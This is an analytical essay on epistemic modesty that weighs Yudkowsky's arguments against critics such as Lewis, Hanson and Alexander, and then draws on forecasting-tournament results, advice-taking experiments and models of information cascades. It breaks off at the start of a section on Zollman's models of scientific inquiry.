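Yudkowsky thought that modest people were relying on an unstated rule, which he wrote down and called Rule M. A person following it replaces a specific belief about themselves, such as "I judge well because I use Bayes's rule", with a more general one, such as "I have a better way of forming beliefs than most people". Many others hold the general belief too, including people who rely on the Bible or on the words of Mohammed. The person works out how often these people are wrong on average and takes that as their own chance of being wrong. They may not adjust it for whatever makes them different, because most of the others also think they are different.

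Suppose 1,000 people believe they judge better than average. A hundred of them have practised on questions with known answers, and are wrong 20% of the time. The other 900 are wrong half the time. The whole group is wrong 47% of the time on average, so under Rule M someone who has practised should expect that error rate instead of 20%. Yudkowsky cited the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that a good reasoner uses all the available evidence, including evidence for unwelcome conclusions.

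He then argued that Rule M has absurd consequences. Someone had suggested to him that people should think of their brains as randomly assigned receivers whose signals are opinions, so that nobody could assume their own receiver was better than average. Yudkowsky asked why the man did not then believe in God, as most people do. "No," the man replied. "Just no." Yudkowsky thought that averaging everyone's opinions might require about 80% credence in God. A person who refuses to accept that figure is already deciding for himself when the majority is wrong. Such a person could count only the members of the US National Academy of Sciences, who mostly don't believe in God, but then a believer could count only priests.

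Yudkowsky also applied the rule to his 2006 example of the first superintelligent AI. The AI would remember being built by engineers, but psychiatric patients have memories too, perhaps of being chosen by God. If the AI may not use the difference between its memories and theirs, it should conclude that it is probably a patient.

Alexander (2017), in *Book Review*, described a case where something like Rule M gives the right answer. Three patients in a psychiatric hospital in Ypsilanti, Michigan, each believed he was Jesus. Each could see that the other two were deluded, but none concluded that he was too. Alexander imagined one of them objecting that an archangel had told him who he was, while his rival had only seen a dove. The details that make a person feel exceptional can therefore be decisive, as they are for the AI, or worthless, as they are for the patients.

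Yudkowsky's last example made his earlier remark about dreamers more precise. People are asleep about a third of the time and usually don't know it, so under Rule M you should be only 67% sure that you are awake. Rule M should give a higher figure, because people don't spend the whole night dreaming that they are awake. If they dreamed this for two hours and were awake for sixteen, the rule would give 16/18, or 89%. But the objection still works, because nobody reading a page in daylight should be only 89% sure of being awake.

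These examples refute Rule M as a general principle. But like the dreamer example from 2006, they are unusually favourable to the dissenter, and an ordinary dissenter still needs to know how much weight to give weaker evidence.

Yudkowsky noticed that people kept asking what would happen if a crackpot said the same thing. After he explained why he sometimes disagreed with mainstream experts, one person asked him, "But then what do you say to the Republican?" He answered with Flon's law, a saying among programmers that nobody will ever invent a language in which it is even slightly hard to write bad code. Likewise, he argued, a fool could misuse any advice about reasoning, and people determined to be wrong will ignore advice to be modest anyway.

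This is a good answer to anyone who wants a foolproof rule. But people may ask because they want to know whether they are the crackpot, and Flon's law doesn't help them find out. If crackpots give a certain reason for trusting themselves as often as good judges do, that reason is no evidence, even to the person who gives it. "I wrote down fifty predictions at 80%, and 41 came true" is therefore a better reason than "I have studied how to reason", which is weak, because fewer crackpots can truthfully claim such a record.

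### Learning to defer to Anna Salamon

Yudkowsky did defer to some people. He described learning to defer to his colleague Anna Salamon, who later led the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. They wanted to teach people to ignore sunk costs, the time or money already spent that they can't get back. Yudkowsky planned to write a careful script that local LessWrong groups could use. Salamon wanted to find some volunteers, improvise a lesson and see what happened. Yudkowsky expected an improvised lesson to fail, and since most attempts to correct people's biases fail, he thought he would learn little from one more failure.

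They spent a couple of months on the script. One of the more experienced group leaders tried it, and by Yudkowsky's standards it failed miserably. He decided he should never carefully prepare something he could improvise and test immediately, even if he expected the improvised version to fail. He also gave up on scripts for local groups and adopted Salamon's plan of training teachers who could try things, fail and try again quickly.

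Yudkowsky also became reluctant to disagree with Salamon once she had heard his reasons and still thought he was wrong. It had surprised him to be wrong after she understood and rejected his argument and he still judged himself more likely to be right. He took this as evidence that he was no better than she was at telling which of them was thinking more clearly, and he thought Cowen and Hanson's argument against persistent disagreement applied to the two of them for this reason. He had not concluded that her first guesses were usually better than his, and he admitted that he had not kept track.

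A single dispute can justify a change this large only if he had been very sure of himself. Suppose he was 80% confident that he was the better judge of such disputes, and expected a better judge to lose only one in ten of them and equals to lose half each. Losing one should then lower his confidence to 44%. If he expected a better judge to lose three in ten, it should fall only to 71%. He would have learned much more by keeping count of their disagreements.

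Yudkowsky pointed out that the usual modest advice would not have helped. Only two people were involved, so there was no majority to follow, and anyone comparing their public records at the time would have backed him. This is a fair objection to judging people by their reputations. But someone who had treated Salamon as an equal from the start, rather than waiting for her to prove him wrong, would probably have tried her easy experiment first and avoided losing most of the two months.

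Yudkowsky had a similar experience with Nick Bostrom. He had been confident that Bostrom could achieve nothing in a university and was staying in one for bad reasons. Then Bostrom founded a research institute at Oxford that did interesting work. Yudkowsky still doubted the value of one of Bostrom's interests, AI systems that only answer questions. But he reconsidered it from time to time, because Bostrom knew about his doubts and still thought the idea might matter.

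He didn't treat everyone this way. If the average person were Salamon or Bostrom, he wrote, the world would look very different. He thought the same was true of his readers, though he said he would take this back if more than 30% of humanity read the book.

### What survives against Lewis

Lewis does not accept Rule M. He gives more weight to people who know more, reason better or have better records. He asks dissenters "How are you better?", but allows that some may have a good answer. The objection about God doesn't work against him, because he has reasons for discounting most believers' opinions.

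Lewis even shows how to use a sign of poor judgement to choose between experts. Philosophers who believe in God are much more likely than others to be incompatibilists, who think that free will cannot exist if earlier causes determine everything people do. Someone confident that belief in God is irrational could therefore discount the believers' views and become more confident that free will and determinism are compatible. Lewis accepts this reasoning, but points out that the remaining philosophers are far from unanimous, so nobody should become extremely confident.

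Yudkowsky's argument still has some force against Lewis. Lewis has to use his own judgement to choose his peers, so he cannot object to dissenters merely because they claim to have noticed something that sets them apart. He has to argue that what they have noticed is weak evidence.

Lewis applies that argument to people who pick a side in economics. Suppose someone studies macroeconomics for several months and becomes confident in one school of thought, though experts remain divided. An outsider who heard that one more amateur had joined this school would hardly change their mind. Lewis thinks the amateur shouldn't change their mind much either, since the news doesn't become more important just because it is about them. Yudkowsky thinks that people who can follow the arguments can often pick the right side in such disputes.

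To illustrate the disagreement, suppose 5% of the people who dissent from some expert consensus are right. Some sign of good judgement, such as a record of accurate predictions, appears in 80% of those who are right and 20% of those who are wrong. Out of 1,000 dissenters, 50 are right, and 40 of them have the sign. The other 950 are wrong, and 190 of them have it too. A dissenter with the sign therefore has a 40 in 230 chance of being right, or about 17%.

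Rule M would keep this person at 5%, which is clearly a mistake, because the sign has more than tripled the chance that the person is right. But the experts are still probably right. The sign is four times as common among dissenters who are right as among those who are wrong, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 4. A dissenter who starts at 5% needs a ratio of 19 to reach 50%. A sign that appears in 95% of those who are right and 5% of those who are wrong would be just strong enough. Yudkowsky is therefore right that the sign must count, though Lewis is also right that it may not be strong enough to favor the dissenter over the experts.

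Two unrelated signs, each with a ratio of four, have a combined ratio of 16 and raise the chance that a dissenter is right from 5% to 46%. But the signs that Yudkowsky lists for himself are closely related. He knows Bayes's rule, has read about sunk costs and the research on correcting biases, and has practised estimating probabilities. A person with one of these signs probably has the others. Suppose that among dissenters with one sign, 90% of those who are right and 60% of those who are wrong also have another. The combined ratio is then only six, and the chance is 24%.

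### Blind empiricism

In the chapter "Blind Empiricism", Yudkowsky discussed people who distrust theories in general. They had good reasons to. In a 2002 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, people who described in detail how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished an average of three days before Christmas. Yudkowsky accepted such results, but thought many people had learned from them to avoid predicting anything from an understanding of how it works.

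Yudkowsky gave three examples from his own conversations. In one, he asked to see the code for some AI experiments before learning the results, to test whether he could predict them. A technically trained supporter objected, and Yudkowsky came to think the supporter had understood him to be proposing predictions instead of experiments.

Yudkowsky also talked with a startup founder who wanted to show users a very early version of a web application. He predicted that they wouldn't want it, because it was not yet the best tool for anything they were trying to do. He told the founder that showing users a product at this stage doesn't test a real hypothesis, so the founder would learn nothing when people turned it down.

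The third conversation was with a founder who sold physical goods, which Yudkowsky disguised as "Snowshoes". The founder didn't expect his company to outgrow the average company in a related business, "Flippers". Yudkowsky asked how many people would be better off with the new Snowshoes, which they would use quite differently from Flippers. The founder thought this was too much like fantasy. Yudkowsky replied that a company is unlikely to reach even the average unless its founder has some idea of how it will grow.

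Aaronson, who had written about Aumann's theorem, thought these chapters were the weakest part of a book he otherwise loved. In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he complained that Yudkowsky had removed so many details from the conversations that the advice could be excellent or terrible, depending on what was missing. He also sided with the founder of the web startup, because watching people use an early version may reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. For example, users may never notice a website's clever features because they can't work out how to create an account.

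Yudkowsky partly allowed for this when he suggested sitting a friend in front of the product to see what went wrong. But his advice to the founder is hard to reconcile with what Salamon had taught him, which was to try the improvised version even when he expected it to fail, because he couldn't know what he would learn.

Aaronson also partly disagreed with Yudkowsky's view that a theory's supporters should say in advance what it predicts. He thought they should have the chance to do so but shouldn't have the final say, because if they alone could decide what the theory predicts, they could always explain away an awkward result. He thought other people should be able to work out the predictions for themselves.

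Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, thought Yudkowsky went too far in attacking the outside view. Yudkowsky had repeated his claim that it fails in new situations. In *Book review*, McCluskey (2017) contrasted this claim with the advice of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Tetlock reports that the best forecasters search creatively for comparisons even when an event seems unique, and he advises people to balance the inside and outside views. McCluskey thought Tetlock knew more about the subject than Yudkowsky did, and that Yudkowsky treated the two methods as rivals when they work better together.

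### Why people are modest

Yudkowsky first argued that modesty was mistaken and then tried to explain why people find it attractive, because he thought it was bad form to discuss the motives behind an idea before showing what is wrong with it. He gave two explanations for its appeal, anxious underconfidence and status regulation.

Anxious underconfidence is a fear of failing that is out of proportion to the consequences of failure. Yudkowsky had spoken to someone who wanted experience at a startup and had programmed in every previous job, but thought they might need three months of study before interviewing at a company like Google. Yudkowsky suggested going to one interview to see what happened. He had met someone else who liked physics but planned to become a nurse because they were certain they could succeed at nursing. He told people that if they couldn't remember failing at anything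 in the last six months, they weren't trying hard enough things.

Yudkowsky thought the clearest symptom of underconfidence was that people don't test their low opinion of themselves, even when a test would be easy and failing it would do no real harm. He estimated that about 90% of the advice he gave in person was to be less underconfident, and 10% was to be less overconfident. To support his 2009 claim that people overcorrect after learning about a bias, he now cited Bodenhausen, Macrae and Hugenberg, who wrote in 2003 that psychologists had documented many cases of overcorrection. The passage he quoted concerns biased judgements in general, so it doesn't show that people who learn about overconfidence become underconfident.

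A commenter on the chapter thought that overconfidence was much more common than underconfidence. If half of all people are 90% confident that something is true and the other half are 90% confident that it is false, only half of them are right. The commenter added that people have every incentive to look confident because it impresses employers and investors. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky, saying he was describing the effective altruists and rationalists he met, not people in general.

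Both sides could be right about the same people. Someone can be far too sure of their opinion about monetary policy and far too doubtful that they could get a job as a programmer. Similarly, Moore and Healy had found that people were too sure of particular answers but ranked themselves too low compared with others on difficult tasks. So Yudkowsky's advice to try more interviews may be sound, but it doesn't follow that the same people should disagree with experts more often.

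McCluskey recognized anxious underconfidence in himself but thought Yudkowsky's explanation of it was incomplete. He suggested that people react to rejection as if it could kill them, which it often could until fairly recently. He also suggested that people get less blame for a choice they never seriously considered. And many, he thought, judge their lives by how many of their decisions were right, when they should add up how much good those decisions did. Someone with nine failures and one enormous success looks bad by the first method but very good by the second.

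Yudkowsky uses "status regulation" to mean the urge to put people down when they claim more status than others think they deserve. Status is scarce, so he expected people to guard it with put-downs that are hard to answer, such as "Who are you to think you know better?" No argument about the subject will satisfy someone who asks this. He said he hardly felt this urge himself, and had taken years to see that people can offend others just by saying they hope to do something important. He had thought only false claims of past achievement would cause offence.

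His evidence was mostly that people who try to do much better than their peers often hear that they are overconfident, while people who don't even try to match their peers rarely hear that they are underconfident. Since both mistakes are equally bad for accuracy, this suggests that some talk of the outside view has more to do with manners than with accuracy. But people may also criticize ambitious claims more often because they are more often false.

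Alexander made a related objection. Suppose John has never taken a mathematics class and says he has proved that P = NP, a famous claim about which problems computers can solve quickly. People will doubt him because they are using a rule that is usually right, not because they want to protect the status of professors. Alexander thought that when they misuse the same rule elsewhere, the simplest explanation is an honest mistake.

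Even if Yudkowsky were right about everyone's motives, this would not show that modest people are wrong. If only 5% of dissenters are right, that figure holds whether or not the person citing it is envious or anxious. Yudkowsky made much the same point, and admitted that he disliked writing about the motives of his friend John, who had defended the Bank of Japan.

### Hero licensing

*Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017) sets out the theory of status at greater length. It is a dialogue about Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he began in 2010. He wrote most of the dialogue in 2014. In it, a critic called Pat Modesto meets the Yudkowsky of 2010 in a park, and a masked stranger, who is the Yudkowsky of 2014, describes how the novel will turn out. The novel will have more than 15 million page views and more reviews than any of the more than 500,000 other Harry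 Potter stories on a popular website. It will also lead a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad to attend workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute.

The younger Yudkowsky gives a success of this size a 10% chance. He would happily bet on it at odds of 20 to 1 and would be nervous about betting against it at 4 to 1, so he chose a figure in between. Pat gives it 0.1%. Pat supposes that 90% of the 500,000 stories are terrible and 90% of the rest are uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious competitors. If Yudkowsky can get into the top tenth of these, he has a one in 500 chance of being the best. Pat halves this to allow for better writers on other sites.

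Pat also asks Yudkowsky what has to go right, and assigns a probability to each answer. Yudkowsky must stay enthusiastic (80%), write fast enough (50%), get the story in his head onto the page (25%) and learn quickly from his mistakes (50%). Multiplying these gives 5%, before Pat considers whether readers will like the book. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who stays enthusiastic is more likely to write quickly, so Pat should not treat the steps as independent. A project can also succeed after one of its steps fails. And people tend to give a middling probability to anything they are asked about, so a critic can make the final probability as low as they like by adding more steps.

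If a plan has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of succeeding, the plan has an 11% chance. If the later steps are much more likely once the earlier ones have succeeded, so that each has a 95% chance, the plan's chance rises to 60%. But Yudkowsky goes too far when he suggests that people should give up multiplying the probabilities of steps altogether. The calculation is correct when a plan needs ten things to go right, and it protects people from being carried away by a detailed and exciting plan.

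When Pat asks why anyone should trust his 10%, Yudkowsky says that he has tested himself. In his last test at CFAR, he gave ten ranges, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true answer, and nine of them did. He also cites a study in which 12% of participants were not overconfident, and says that with practice he should be able to match the best tenth of college students. That hope is reasonable, but ten questions are a weak test. A perfectly calibrated person would get exactly nine right 39% of the time, and someone whose ranges contain the answer only 80% of the time would still do so 27% of the time.

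Pat is most upset to learn that Yudkowsky has never written a Harry Potter story, has not consulted any of the leading writers, and has not read all of the original books. Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license", meaning that Pat wants proof that Yudkowsky already has enough status to attempt something so ambitious. Yudkowsky says he has read the best of the competing stories and can judge their quality directly, so he learns little more from the number of competitors.

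Another critic, Maude Stevens, insists that making an important contribution to AI safety is much harder than writing popular fan fiction. Pat thinks it is easier, because hardly anyone is working on the problem. Yudkowsky says each of them is defending the hierarchy they care about. Maude assumes that if the problem were important, academics would already be working on it. When she hears that few are, she assumes that research funders have studied the problem and had good reasons to wait. Yudkowsky asks where they published their analysis. He thinks Maude starts from the feeling that an outsider like him can't have found something important, and then imagines academics and funders wise enough to make this true.

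The question about the missing analysis is a good one, because anyone can look for the analysis. The rest of the dialogue illustrates Yudkowsky's theory but is not evidence for it, since he wrote the critics' lines as well as his own. The novel's success is not strong evidence either. He wrote the dialogue after the novel had succeeded, and his masked stranger admits that he wouldn't have thought of it in these terms at the time. The success would be stronger evidence if he and a real Pat had written down their estimates of 10% and 0.1% in 2010, because it would have been a hundred times as likely on his estimate as on Pat's. He also chose which of his projects to write about. A person who tries ten projects, each with a 1% chance of great success, has nearly a 10% chance of at least one great success.

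One reader thought the dialogue was better argued than most of the book, while others found it too long. Another realized he had never estimated the chances that his own creative ideas would succeed, and began doing so. Another pointed out that Pat ignores a useful piece of evidence: Yudkowsky has already started the novel and says it is going well. Many people claim they could solve a famous problem, but fewer have spent months on it and can report progress.

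### What marks out a justified dissenter

Robin Hanson, who had debated modesty with Yudkowsky since 2006, thought Yudkowsky had really written two books. In *Why Be Contrarian?*, Hanson (2017) called the one about institutions excellent and added simpler examples of people who do better by acting for themselves. Drivers with a GPS can find better routes than the official road signs show, because the people who put up the signs want to please residents who dislike traffic. Investors can buy index funds even though many advisers recommend picking shares.

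But Hanson saw no connection between broken institutions and the claim that readers can often tell which side is right when experts disagree. Reasonable people could all agree that an institution is broken, and all buy index funds. Broken institutions therefore don't explain why people should disagree, or which of them is right.

Hanson wrote that to justify picking a side, people need to be better at judging who is right than the disputing experts, not just better than the general public. Yudkowsky pointed to his knowledge of Bayes's rule and his work on his own biases, but offered no evidence that people with these advantages pick the right side more often, or often enough to justify disagreements as large as his. In the example above, he had not shown that the likelihood ratio was four, let alone 19. Hanson added that other things Yudkowsky lacks, such as relevant experience, may also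 be signs of good judgement.

Hanson also noticed that Yudkowsky expected great things from organizations he had helped to found. Yudkowsky thought his institute could do better than academia because it relied on individual donors and had avoided academia's bad incentives. He also thought CFAR could conceivably speed up innovation worldwide by a noticeable amount, given twenty times its budget and several years of experiments. Hanson guessed that Yudkowsky was really confident because he believed that he and his friends cared more about the truth than others did. Some people do care more, but almost every side in almost every dispute says this about itself.

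The same part of the book disappointed Alexander, who called it "basically a hit job" on the outside view. Yudkowsky had written that he would take modesty seriously if he saw modest people using it to outperform him and achieve great things. Alexander thought this was the wrong test, because modesty is meant to prevent disasters, and avoiding a disaster doesn't make anyone famous. He gave the example of his father, who used to come out of time-share sales presentations convinced that he should buy one immediately. His family reminded him that everyone who bought one regretted it, and he never bought one.

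Alexander accepted that Yudkowsky's readers were probably better judges than most people, so advice to trust themselves might suit them. He compared the advice to a book, sent only to Warren Buffett, that tells its reader to buy lots of shares because he is a brilliant investor. It would be good advice if it reached Buffett, but it would not help anyone discover whether they were Buffett.

McCluskey was more willing to let people decide this for themselves. He wrote that anyone who claims to see a flaw in a respected institution needs decent evidence of being above average in the relevant skills, and that plenty of people have it. He was not convinced that modesty is harmful in general, but he thought the book helped identify where it does the most harm. He suspected that this was in decisions unlike any that people faced during human evolution, such as planning a startup or writing a novel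 for a million readers, and he expected arrogance to do the most harm there too.

Aaronson also questioned the theory of institutions. In about two-thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies, the obstacle was one person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off but chose not to. He did not think that he or his friends would have behaved the same way in that job. A reader of Alexander's review replied that any system which one lazy or stupid person can break is badly designed, and that helping may have been worse for the official than Aaronson realized, for example because it created a small risk of having to justify the decision to a superior.

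Hanson made one large concession, which was that people trying to make a major discovery have to question accepted views and think arguments through for themselves. If only unusually good judges have much chance of succeeding, these people may do best to assume they are such judges while they work. He thought it might be better still to limit this assumption to the areas where they hope to make the discovery, though he wasn't sure people could do that. On everything else, they should keep asking whether they have missed signs that they judge worse than the people they disagree with.

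Hanson left open how anyone could find this out. A commenter on Yudkowsky's book had suggested that Yudkowsky could begin by entering a forecasting tournament.

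## Evidence from forecasting tournaments, advice experiments and models of inquiry

The commenter wanted Yudkowsky to enter a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. In these tournaments, people give probabilities for events such as elections and border clashes, and the organizers score them once they know what happened. The results can show whether some people reliably judge better than others and how often anyone beats a crowd's combined forecast, but they can't settle who is right about monetary policy or AI.

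### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, university teams competed in a tournament for IARPA to forecast hundreds of world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. The researchers recruited more than 2,000 volunteers and randomly assigned most of them to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to discuss the questions in teams. Some also got a 45-minute lesson in probability. After the first year, the researchers took 60 of the best performers, called them superforecasters, and put them in five teams of their own.

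The tournament used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), so always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question earns 0.5. In the second year, untrained people working alone averaged 0.46 in the first week of a question and 0.26 in the last. Superforecasters averaged 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last, so they were about as accurate at the start of a question as the untrained people were at the end.

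Mellers and colleagues found no sign that the superforecasters' scores fell back toward the average in the second year, as they should have if the superforecasters had merely been lucky in the first. However, working in elite teams probably raised the scores and may have hidden some of the luck. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and the correlation between all forecasters' accuracy in successive years was 0.65.

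*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports similar correlations, of about 0.7, between forecasters' accuracy in one season and the next. But past accuracy had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the accuracy of a single forecast. A good record is therefore strong evidence of how well someone will do over a season, but only weak evidence that they are right on a single question, which is usually what dissenters want to be trusted on.

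A convincing record also takes a long time to build. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calculates that a forecaster whose probabilities are off by 10% still has a 16% chance of outscoring a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. Yudkowsky's test at CFAR had ten questions.

Combined forecasts did better than nearly all individual forecasters. The project's formula for combining them gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. Its official predictions beat the average of a control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. In a companion post to the AI Impacts page, Kokotajlo (2019) notes that only one person, the superforecaster Doug Lorch, seems to have beaten the formula in the second year.

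Well-organized amateurs can roughly match professionals on short-term political questions, but there is little evidence that they do much better. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) examines the study behind the common claim that superforecasters did 30% better than intelligence analysts who had secret information. The study didn't test superforecasters separately. It compared a prediction market in which analysts traded with a forecasting project's best formula for combining its volunteers' forecasts, which the researchers picked afterwards from many. When the volunteers used a market too, they did about as well as the analysts, and the plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did worse. IFP's *Can policymakers trust forecasters* puts the amateurs' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, small enough to be chance.

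Most of the questions closed within a year. In an earlier study by Tetlock, experts' accuracy fell toward chance when they forecast about five years ahead, and superforecasters have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

### Extremizing and the argument of 2017

The project's formula also extremized the averaged forecast, pushing it away from 50%, for example from 70% to 90%. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, explain that this helps when people have different information. Suppose two people start at even odds, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that takes them to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Their average is 70%, but someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, or 84%. With three such people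 the figure would be 93%. If they had all read the same newspaper article instead, the figure would stay at 70% however many people had read it.

The project's results fit this explanation. Heavy extremizing worked best for large numbers of people working alone, and teams needed less. Teams of superforecasters needed none, because they had already shared what they knew. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) reports that groups who rated themselves as more expert also seemed to need less extremizing. Extremizing is still risky when nobody knows how much the forecasters' information overlaps. An expert whom AI Impacts interviewed thought the method's success in the tournament was a fluke, and expected it to usually bring small gains but occasionally large losses.

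Both sides cited these results as support in the 2017 discussion of Yudkowsky's chapter. The commenter who urged him to compete said that careful aggregates beat almost all individuals, and that the exceptions were nearly always lucky. A second commenter replied that superforecasters beat the average participant year after year, and that extremizing made their forecasts worse, which suggested that they were not being modest. The first commenter thought the effect of extremizing suggested that they were. If two peers each reach 70% from separate evidence, he or she argued, the modest response is for both to go above 70%, so people whose forecasts need no extremizing have presumably learned from each other already. The second commenter answered that the superforecasters might just as well have been ignoring everyone else.

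The tournament's design favours the first explanation, since the superforecasters worked in teams and talked a great deal. Their lasting advantage is compatible with Lewis's view, because he always accepted that some people judge better than others. Yudkowsky never denied that combining good judges' opinions helps, so the success of aggregates doesn't refute him either. As another commenter pointed out, the two sides agree that people with good records deserve more weight. They disagree about how much weight to give people who have no record but seem to reason well.

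In the tournament, training in probability, which included warnings about overconfidence and advice to look for similar past cases, improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year. This partly answers Hanson's complaint that Yudkowsky had not shown that people with his kind of knowledge judge better. But the effect is much smaller than the gap between ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, who also put in far more work, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

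McCluskey's defence of the outside view also gets some support. When forecasters noted which parts of their training they had used, the forecasts based on similar past cases averaged a score of 0.17, where lower is better, and the next best group averaged 0.26. Kokotajlo suspects that questions with good comparisons may simply have been easier.

Mellers and colleagues' 2023 article reports that the forecasters whose answers were closest to the combined forecast tended to be among the most accurate, so disagreeing with the crowd was on average a bad sign. But it also describes how other researchers improved the combined forecast by making it bolder when the spread of answers suggested a contrarian minority, even though they knew nothing about who was in it. The minority's opinions contained useful information, although its members were probably less accurate on average.

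### What people do with advice

Tournament forecasters volunteer, practise and see their scores, but psychologists have also studied how ordinary people use a second opinion. In the usual experiment, a person estimates something such as the distance between two cities, sees someone else's estimate, and may then change their own. If they start at 100, see 200 and finish at 130, they have given the advice a weight of 30%. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger argued in 2000 that people typically give advice too little weight, a tendency they called egocentric discounting. One proposed cause, according to *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's.

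*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from about 17,000 people. On average, people moved their estimates 39% of the way toward the advice. They moved 32% of the way when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The true figures may be somewhat lower, because weak results seem to be missing from the published studies.

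If an adviser is as accurate as you are and makes unrelated errors, moving 50% of the way toward their estimate minimizes your typical error. Moving 39% makes that error only about 2% larger. But 39% is an average across different habits. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick reported in 2009 that people often pick one of the two estimates outright, when most would do better by always averaging. Someone who ignores an equally good adviser has a typical error 41% larger than someone who averages.

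The loss can also be large when the adviser is an expert. If the adviser's typical error is half of yours and you move 48% of the way to the adviser's estimate, your typical error is 28% larger than it could have been and 15% larger than if you had copied the adviser.

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, found that people give their own judgement too much weight even when they're told how good their adviser is. In two experiments, 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, then saw the answer and confidence of one of seven artificial advisers. In the second experiment, the researchers described both the adviser's abilities and the participant's own, but participants didn't consistently adjust for what they knew about the adviser. These mistakes substantially reduced their accuracy, especially when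 the adviser was good.

These experiments support Lewis's view that people rarely defer enough. They don't directly test Yudkowsky's claim that his own readers defer too much, because the participants mostly judged things like distances and moving dots, and few had spent years reading about bias.

### How much your own view should count

A person who knows less than the experts may still improve on their estimate, but only if the person's errors are sufficiently independent of theirs. Call your typical error s, the experts' typical error e, and the correlation between the two r. If you give your estimate a weight of w and theirs 1 − w, the square of the combined estimate's typical error is

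w²s² + (1 − w)²e² + 2w(1 − w)rse.

This is smallest when

w = (e² − rse) / (s² + e² − 2rse).

Suppose your typical error is 2 and the experts' is 1. If you defer to them completely, your typical error will be 1. The table shows what happens if you don't.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on your estimate | Typical error at that weight | Typical error if you split the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
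| 0 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.97 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.32 |

At best, your estimate reduces the error by 11%. At a correlation of 0.5 it doesn't reduce the error at all, though it may still be sensible. In general, a less accurate judge can improve on the experts' estimate by moving partway toward their own view only if the correlation r is below e/s, the ratio of the experts' error to the judge's. An amateur whose errors are ten times the experts' needs a correlation below 0.1, which is unlikely for somebody who learned the subject from the experts' books.

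The last column shows that people who wrongly think they are the experts' equals, and so average their own estimate with the experts', will do worse than people who copy the experts without thinking about the question. With independent errors, you beat pure deference as long as you give your own estimate a weight below 0.4, so the weight doesn't have to be exact.

The formula assumes that nobody's errors lean in one direction on average, and that you know s, e and r. For a question about the distant future, you can only guess these values from how you and the experts did on other questions. A dissenter can still use the formula to support their view by showing that they have a low error rate and a source of information or method that the experts don't share. Knowing a neglected fact can help an otherwise poor judge, but being clever in the same way as the experts helps very little.

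### When deference harms the group

Deferring can make each person more accurate while making the group less so. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this as an information cascade. Suppose people choose one at a time between two restaurants, one of which is better. Each person has a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and can see where earlier people went. If the first two choose the same restaurant, the third should follow them even if her hint favors the other, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same, so their choices reveal nothing about their own hints.

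If people follow their own hint whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, the crowd has a 16% chance of settling on the worse restaurant. Each later arrival still gains by deferring, because the crowd is right 84% of the time and their own hint only 70%. But if a hundred people had announced their hints, the majority would almost never have been wrong.

Partial deference has a similar effect on estimates. A commenter on Lewis's essay simulated people guessing a cow's weight in turn, with each combining their own guess with the average so far. When a thousand people each gave that average a weight of 80%, their final average was only about as accurate as 13 independent guesses.

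This is why the distinction Finney and Lewis drew between impressions and all-things-considered beliefs matters. A person might say, "My impression is 80%, but all things considered I'd say 30%." A listener who hears only the 30% can't tell whether the speaker has found independent evidence or is repeating the consensus.

Reporting both figures can be hard, because someone who has read a field's literature for years may not know what they would have thought without it. Tournaments also give forecasters no reason to work out an impression, since scoring rules such as Brier's reward them for their all-things-considered belief. A commenter in the 2017 discussion suggested that immodest forecasters might improve a tournament's accuracy more than their own, because they try harder to find errors. He compared them to active traders, who make markets more efficient but lose money as a group.

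Sharing reasons also helps. In the Good Judgment Project, people who saw only the spread of others' forecasts did better than people who saw nothing, and teams that exchanged articles and arguments did better still. In a cascade, people see only each other's conclusions, so they can't discover that those conclusions all rest on the same two hints.

### Investigating a view that is probably false

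Unlike restaurant-goers, who receive their hints whatever they do, researchers have to gather their evidence, so a group that agrees too early may stop gathering it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this in papers published in 2007 and 2010. His simulated scientists choose between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better, sees their own results and those of certain colleagues, and updates their beliefs by Bayes's rule.

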